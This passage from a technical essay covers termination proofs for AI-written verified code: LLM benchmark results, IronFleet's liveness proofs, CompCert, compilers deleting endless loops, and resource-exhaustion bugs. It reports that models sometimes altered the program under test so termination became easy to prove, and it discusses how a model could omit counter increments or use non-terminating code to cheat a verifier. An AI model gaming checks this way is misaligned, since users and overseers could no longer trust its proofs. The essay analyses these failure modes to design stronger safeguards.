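Some of the failures were due to the checker rather than the model. RAINFALL failed to prove nine programs with DeepSeek. Five of them involved remainders or multiplication, and Ultimate Automizer could not check the measures proposed for these within 60 seconds. With a limit of ten minutes, it confirmed the measures for three of the five.

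The models also sometimes changed the code to make termination easier to prove. In the loop above, each pass subtracts y from x, but a model may write a program that subtracts 1 instead. In the changed program, x is a valid measure, and every assertion holds. RAINFALL compares the code with the original to catch such changes, and it reported three on the 170 programs. A termination requirement therefore needs the same protection for existing code that DafnyPro provides.

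Sixteen other answers had faulty or missing pieces in the four places, such as an assertion that covers only the first phase of a two-phase measure. The model makes this kind of mistake because it writes the assertions itself. In Dafny, it writes only the measure, and the verifier works out what to prove.

The 358 programs are public, so the models' training data may include them or their measures. Li and colleagues argue that no public collection contains the assertions that RAINFALL requires, but a model that has memorized a measure can easily write them.

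### Correct verdicts without proofs

A model can also predict whether a program terminates without proving it. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, using 2,328 C programs from the termination category of the 2025 software verification competition. About two thirds of the programs terminate on every input.

The experiments used the competition's scoring. Correctly answering that a program terminates earns 2 points. Correctly answering that it can run forever earns 1 point, but only with a witness, a graph of program states containing a cycle, that Ultimate Automizer confirms. "Unknown" scores 0. Wrongly answering that a program can run forever loses 16 points, and wrongly answering that it terminates loses 32. In the voting version, the model answers ten times, and any disagreement counts as "unknown".

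| System | Score (maximum 4,079) |
|---|---|
| PROTON, first in the competition | 3,685 |
| GPT-5, with voting | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with voting | 3,448 |
| Ultimate Automizer, second in the competition | 3,334 |
| GPT-5, one answer | 3,211 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one answer | 2,737 |
| AProVE, third in the competition | 2,219 |

Sultan and colleagues did not enter the models in the competition, and the tools ran under strict time and memory limits that did not apply to the models. They confirmed witnesses with only one checker, which probably lowers the models' scores, because the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers confirms it.

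The models were much worse at proving non-termination than at predicting it. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program can run forever, its witness passed the check only 41.4% of the time, compared with 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Formatting errors caused few of these failures.

These figures are for proofs of divergence. An answer that a program terminates earned 2 points without a proof, so the high scores are not evidence that the models could have written a termination measure.

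A verifier cannot use the answer "terminates" alone, because it includes no measure to check. A tool could accept the answer as an assumption, but the result would be only as reliable as the model. Under the competition's scoring, answering "terminates" has a positive expected score if the answer is right more than 94% of the time (32 divided by 34), which is a reasonable standard for a contest but too low for a proof.

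When a language model judges whether programs terminate, its error rate matters more if the system keeps whichever of many attempts passes, as AlphaVerus did. If the judge wrongly approved 1% of non-terminating programs, with independent errors, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of 256 such programs passed. A false termination measure fails the verifier's check however many times a model submits it.

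In a smaller test, Sultan and colleagues asked for a condition describing exactly the inputs on which a program runs forever, which is more useful to a verifier. For Hoare's division this would be y = 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a condition equivalent to the human answer in 87% of first attempts on 40 short programs, and in 76.7% on 40 programs with products or squares. The negation of such a condition is the precondition that total correctness needs. A programmer could add this precondition to the specification and then ask for a measure, and the verifier would reject the proof if the original condition had missed any non-terminating inputs.

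All the models scored lower on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 correctly judged to terminate averaged 4,422 tokens (word fragments), while those it wrongly judged to terminate averaged 13,492. Sultan and colleagues do not claim that length itself is the cause. GPT-5 rarely failed on simple loops, arrays and recursion, but its failures reached 15% on a group of multithreaded programs, where it mostly predicted endless runs that do not occur.

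### The cost of requiring a proof

A termination requirement looks inexpensive for single loops over integers. Even the most expensive model in Li and colleagues' comparison would have cost about $49 for all 170 programs. But the requirement would have rejected some code that terminates. RAINFALL with DeepSeek failed on 25 of 358 terminating programs, about 7%, and adding PROTON reduced this to 12.

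Language models may prove termination more often for ordinary code, because many of these programs come from collections made to test termination provers, while most everyday loops just count up to a limit.

The experiments above fixed the program in advance, so the model had to find a measure for whatever loop it got. In vericoding the model also writes the program, so it can pick a loop with an obvious measure, for example by looping over a list instead of searching until a condition holds. That should make termination proofs easier, though the resulting program may be slower, or may stop at an arbitrary limit if the specification allows it.

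None of the four studies measured the extra effort of proving termination in that setting. A direct test would give a model the same Verus tasks twice, once requiring decreases clauses and once not, and run the resulting programs to distinguish ordinary failures from endless loops.

### Programs outside these experiments

The models in these studies proved measures for small, self-contained code. Kamath and colleagues used C programs with a single loop, as did Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues also ignored integer overflow, so their proofs treat numbers as unlimited, while a compiled program may behave differently when a number becomes too large. Medley and Manolios included functions on lists, but their lists cannot contain a cycle, so walking along one always ends.

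Linked structures in memory can contain cycles, so a program that traverses one may never terminate. Leino's proof for a linked list needed a ghost sequence and a stronger precondition before any termination measure would work, and a model would have to come up with the sequence, the precondition and the measure. The competition programs that Sultan and colleagues used include linked lists, threads and files of tens of thousands of tokens, but the models could answer that a program terminates without proving it.

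Concurrent programs may need a different kind of termination argument. A thread waiting for a lock continues only if another thread releases it, so a measure over the waiting thread's own variables cannot prove that the thread terminates. A proof has to cover the other threads and assume that the scheduler eventually lets each of them run.

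## Endless loops and exhausted resources in verified software

A server should run until somebody shuts it down. A rule that every function must return would reject all servers, so verified servers need one of the exemptions that the looping sort uses. Programmers can confine the exemption to a single outer loop and prove that each pass through it ends.

### How a verified server is built

Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, in *IronFleet* (2015), verified two distributed systems this way in Dafny. IronRSL runs copies of one application on several machines so that it survives failures, and IronKV is a key-value store that spreads its data over several machines. Simplified and in current Dafny syntax, each machine's main routine is:

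```
method Main()
  decreases *
{
  var s := ImplInit();
  while true
    invariant ImplInvariant(s)
    decreases *
  { s := ImplNext(s); }
}
```

On each pass, the handler, `ImplNext`, may read packets, update the machine's state and send replies. It has no `decreases *` mark, so Dafny requires its loops and recursion to terminate. The proof doesn't cover the Microsoft .NET network routines that the handler calls, so a routine that waited forever for a packet would still hang the server.

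The mark on `Main` turns off Dafny's termination check there. If someone deleted the call to `ImplNext`, the loop would still verify, whatever its postcondition. Hawblitzel and colleagues therefore include the main routine in the small amount of code users have to read.

The same division would work in vericoding. A person writes `Main`, and a model writes the handler but cannot change `Main`. The checker rejects the mark everywhere outside `Main`. Banning the mark there too would reject legitimate servers or encourage programmers to disguise them as terminating programs. For example, a loop that counts to 2⁶⁴ has a valid termination measure, but at a billion passes a second it would run for about 585 years.

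### What separates a server from a stuck program

A postcondition cannot distinguish a working server from a frozen one, because neither returns. The specification has to describe what the server does while it runs.

IronFleet's specifications list the permitted steps. In one example from the paper, machines pass around a single lock. The specification keeps a history of the lock's holders and requires every "I hold the lock" message for turn n to come from the nth holder. A machine that never sends a message satisfies this, since it never sends a wrong one. So a frozen server meets a safety specification for the same reason that the looping sort meets its postcondition.

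A liveness requirement rules out the frozen server. The lock's requirement is that, at every moment, each machine will hold the lock at some later moment. Hawblitzel and colleagues proved that an IronRSL client that keeps sending a request eventually gets a reply, and that the IronKV component that resends lost messages eventually delivers every message. To their knowledge, these were the first machine-checked liveness proofs for a practical protocol.

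The proofs rely on the handler cycling through a fixed list of actions, so that if the outer loop runs forever, every action happens infinitely often. Each action must be possible at any time. A machine that doesn't hold the lock can't grant it, so the action becomes "if you hold the lock, grant it to the next machine; otherwise, do nothing". The condition is needed because an action that always permitted doing nothing would let the server idle forever.

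To prove that situation C leads to situation D, one then shows three things:

1. Once C holds, it continues to hold until D does.
2. If the action happens while C holds, D becomes true.
3. The action happens infinitely often.

A full proof is a chain of such steps. In IronRSL, a replica (one of the copies) with an unanswered request eventually suspects that the current leader has failed. It then reports this suspicion to a possible successor, which becomes leader once enough replicas have done the same.

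The liveness proof for IronRSL took 7,869 lines, compared with 3,379 for the proof that its protocol takes only permitted steps. For IronKV the liveness proof was shorter, at 2,093 lines compared with 3,998. The liveness proofs also need assumptions that the safety proofs don't. For IronRSL, enough machines must run their main loops at some minimum rate without exhausting memory, and the network must eventually deliver messages within some maximum delay.

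IronFleet covers only systems in which each machine runs a single thread. Hinrichsen, Stefanesco and colleagues stress that real distributed systems also need several threads per machine.

### What CompCert preserves

A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler preserves the program's behaviour. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it does. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, if the compiler reports no error, the observable behaviour of the code it produces is one of the possible behaviours of the source program.

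The theorem covers programs that never return. In *Combining Small-Step and Big-Step Semantics to Verify Loop Optimizations*, Knothe and Bringmann (2026) describe three kinds of behaviour: a program can terminate, diverge or "go wrong", which means doing something that C leaves undefined. Each has a trace, a list of externally visible events such as calls to `printf`. The compiler may substitute a different behaviour only if the source program goes wrong, and it must still keep the trace up to that point. So if a C version of the looping sort doesn't go wrong, it still hangs after compilation with CompCert.

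CompCert's proof matches steps of the source program with steps of the compiled one, but some source steps compile to nothing. If the source program could take such steps forever, a program that never ends might compile to one that stops. The proof rules this out with a termination measure that decreases whenever the source program takes a step and the compiled program doesn't.

Divergence is hard to define because some programs, such as servers, can produce infinite traces. The classical definition checks a program against a proposed trace one step at a time. A silent step adds nothing to the trace, so an empty endless loop never conflicts with any proposed trace. The definition therefore accepts every infinite trace for that loop, including the output of a working server. CompCert avoids this with separate definitions for programs that eventually stop producing events and programs that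 keep producing them. Knothe and Bringmann use a single definition with a number that, much like a termination measure, limits how many steps can pass before the next event.

Traces don't record time, so the theorem puts no limit on how slowly the compiled program runs.

### Compilers that assume loops finish

Partial correctness rules out wrong answers only if the compiler keeps the program's endless loops, and C and C++ compilers may delete some of them.

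Since 2011, C++ has let a compiler assume that every thread eventually terminates, performs input or output, accesses a volatile variable (one that the compiler may not optimise away), or synchronises with another thread. C's rule from the same year is similar but exempts loops with a constant condition, such as `while (1)`. The rules allow a compiler to remove a loop without first proving that it terminates, if the program never uses the loop's result.

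Some compilers were already doing this. In *C Compilers Disprove Fermat's Last Theorem* (2010), Regehr tested a search for positive whole numbers with a³ = b³ + c³, which don't exist. In simplified form, the function is:

```
fermat():
    begin with a, b and c all equal to 1
    repeat forever:
        if a³ = b³ + c³, return 1
        go to the next combination of a, b and c from 1 to 1000,
        starting again after the last one
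    return 0
```

The search tries a billion combinations and then starts again, so it never ends. No integer overflow occurs, because the largest sum is 2,000,000,000 and a 32-bit integer can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. Yet when compiled with the Intel compiler, the Sun compiler, Open64 or LLVM/Clang 2.7, the program printed "Fermat's Last Theorem has been disproved."

The compilers could determine that `return 0` was unreachable and that the loop had no external effect. If the function had to finish, it had to return 1, so they removed the search and made the function return 1. In an earlier version, Regehr had added a line printing the three numbers, and the compilers kept the search, which never ended.

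A verifier could rightly prove that `fermat` is partially correct, meaning that whenever it returns 1, a solution exists. The source program satisfies this property because it never returns, but the compiled program violated it by returning 1 when no solution exists.

Regehr's *Compilers and Termination Revisited* describes endless loops that are deliberate. The function that Linux 2.6.0 called after a fatal error ended in an empty endless loop. If a compiler had let the function return, the processor would have executed arbitrary code. This happened to a group that compiled embedded software with LLVM. GCC, which many people use for such software, kept the loops in Regehr's tests.

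### Running code that was verified under "false"

A Rust bug more closely resembles the problem with verified code. Rust has types with no values, which correspond to the postcondition "false". In *LLVM loop optimization can make safe programs crash*, RalfJung (2015) declared a function that returned such a type and contained only `loop { }`. LLVM, the optimiser that Rust's compiler uses, removed the loop. The program then continued as if the function had returned a value, reached code with no valid case to execute, and crashed. Another user showed that the same bug could bypass the checks that stop a program from reading outside an array.

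The same thing could happen to verified code that relies on hang(), the endless function with the postcondition "false":

```
read(a, i)
{
    if i >= length(a) { hang() }
    return entry i of a, without a run-time check
}
```

The verifier accepts the array access as safe. If the array has three entries and i is 7, the source program hangs and never performs the access. If the compiler deletes the loop, the compiled program reads memory beyond the end of the array.

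Endless loops are legal in Rust, so this was a compiler bug. *Resolving Rust's forward progress guarantees* (Rousskov, 2020) describes a workaround in which Rust marked code that might loop forever, but the marking lengthened compile times by 3–30%. *Define mustprogress attribute* (atmnpatel, 2020) explains that LLVM had been assuming progress for every language, with no way to opt out for a function or a loop. The new attribute let each language request the assumption where it applies. LLVM 12 fixed the core issue, according to *Infinite loops are optimized out in languages without forward progress guarantees* (Popov, 2021), and Rust's developers closed RalfJung's report in March 2021, more than five years after he filed it.

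Verus programs are Rust programs, so a current Rust compiler should keep their endless loops. The `rolling_max` program from the Verus experiments should therefore hang rather than return an unproved result.

C++ later changed its rule for trivial endless loops. WG21's *Trivial infinite loops are not Undefined Behavior*, a 2024 proposal to the C++ standards committee, gives a program whose `main` contains only `while (true);`. When compiled with recent versions of Clang, the program printed "Hello world!" from a function it never calls. Under the new rule, a compiler must treat an empty loop with a constant true condition as a real endless loop. Jelinek (2024) noted in *Implement C++26 P2809R3* that the committee adopted the change as a correction to the existing standard. In *Implement P2809*, Jabot (2024) applied it in Clang to every C++ version from C++11 on.

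Other loops remain unprotected. In these examples, `done` is an ordinary variable that is false and never changes:

| Loop | C since 2011 | C++ before the change | C++ after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `while (true) { }` | Compiler must keep it | Compiler may delete it | Compiler must keep it |
| `while (true) { if (done) break; }` | Compiler must keep it | Compiler may delete it | Compiler may delete it |
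| `while (!done) { }` | Compiler may delete it | Compiler may delete it | Compiler may delete it |

An endless loop with the condition `i < 1`, where i stays at 0, belongs in the last row. If a verifier translated such a loop directly into C or C++, the compiler could delete it, and the program would then run code that the proof treated as unreachable. As a workaround, Regehr suggests making the loop test a volatile variable. It is simpler to require a termination proof for every function except a fixed outer loop.

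### Programs that finish too late

A proof of total correctness guarantees that a program returns, but it doesn't limit how long that takes. This sort is totally correct:

```
for each ordering r of the input list:
    if r is in ascending order, return r
```

The number of orderings left to try is a termination measure. Every ordering has the same contents as the input, and at least one is ascending, so the loop always finds a correct result. But a list of n different numbers has n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the program may have to try them all. At a generous billion orderings per second, the worst case is:

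| Length of list | Orderings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.004 seconds |
| 15 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 22 minutes |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 77 years |

A test on a list of ten numbers would pass without any noticeable delay.

Slow code is less useful for cheating than code that never terminates, because a slow program must still return a provably correct result when it finishes. A model therefore gains from slow code only when the slow algorithm is easier to prove correct, as brute-force search often is.

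Memory can run out too. If the program stored all the orderings of a list of twelve 8-byte numbers before checking them, it would need 479,001,600 × 96 bytes, or about 46 GB. A recursive insertion sort can also fail, because it makes a million nested calls to sort a million entries. At 64 bytes each, these calls need 64 MB of stack, while a common limit is 8 MB. A standard correctness proof doesn't account for memory or stack limits.

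### Proving a time limit

As Turing noted, a termination measure can also bound the running time. To make a bound part of the specification of a program that sorts n numbers, a programmer can add a ghost counter that goes up by 1 at every comparison, with a postcondition that the counter is at most n². For 20 numbers, the limit is 400 comparisons. Insertion sort meets it with at most 190, but a program that tries every ordering can exceed it because there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

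If a model writes the code, a tool must insert the counter increments. Otherwise the model could leave one out, and the verifier would accept the bound on the smaller count.

Converting a number of steps into seconds requires an assumption about the machine. Hawblitzel and colleagues did this for parts of IronRSL. If the main loop runs at least F times a second and takes one of n actions on each pass, in turn, then each action happens at least F/n times a second, so a situation that one action brings about arrives within n/F seconds. With 1,000 passes a second and ten actions, that is 10 milliseconds, and a chain of five such steps takes at most 50. Because F is assumed, the proof would still be valid if a handler always terminated but sometimes took an hour, although the time limit would then be useless.

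### Crashes around a verified library

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the zlib compression library, together with its proofs. The main theorem is that decompressing the compressor's output returns the original data, for any input smaller than a gigabyte. The theorem requires decompression to succeed, so a decompressor that always reported failure would not satisfy it. But it doesn't cover damaged or malicious files, which the compressor would never produce.

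kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested the library with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent running the test would not know the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours, or roughly 10 milliseconds per run. The published results include no hang, and the agent found no memory errors in the Lean application code. Runs this short are weak evidence about large inputs, where slow code would show.

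One failure was resource exhaustion. lean-zip's archive parser crashed on a 156-byte ZIP file that listed the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The parser tried to allocate that much memory without first checking the listed size against the size of the file. The ordinary `unzip` program does this check. The agents had not verified the archive parser, but a proof that it terminates with correct results would not have ruled out the crash, because Lean's logic has no limit on memory. The specification would also have needed to limit how much memory the parser may request.

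The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To allocate an array of n bytes, the runtime added 24 bytes for a header. With n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum overflowed a 64-bit integer and wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and could then read far more data than that into the array.

In February 2026, an audit of the original C zlib found an endless loop. James (2026), in *zlib security audit by 7asecurity*, lists it as a medium-severity flaw in `crc32_combine64`, which combines checksums, and attributes it to an arithmetic shift. Such a shift halves a number but keeps its sign, so shifting −1 gives −1 again. A loop that shifts a length until it reaches zero therefore never ends if the length is negative. A verifier that required a termination measure would reject such a loop until someone excluded negative lengths.
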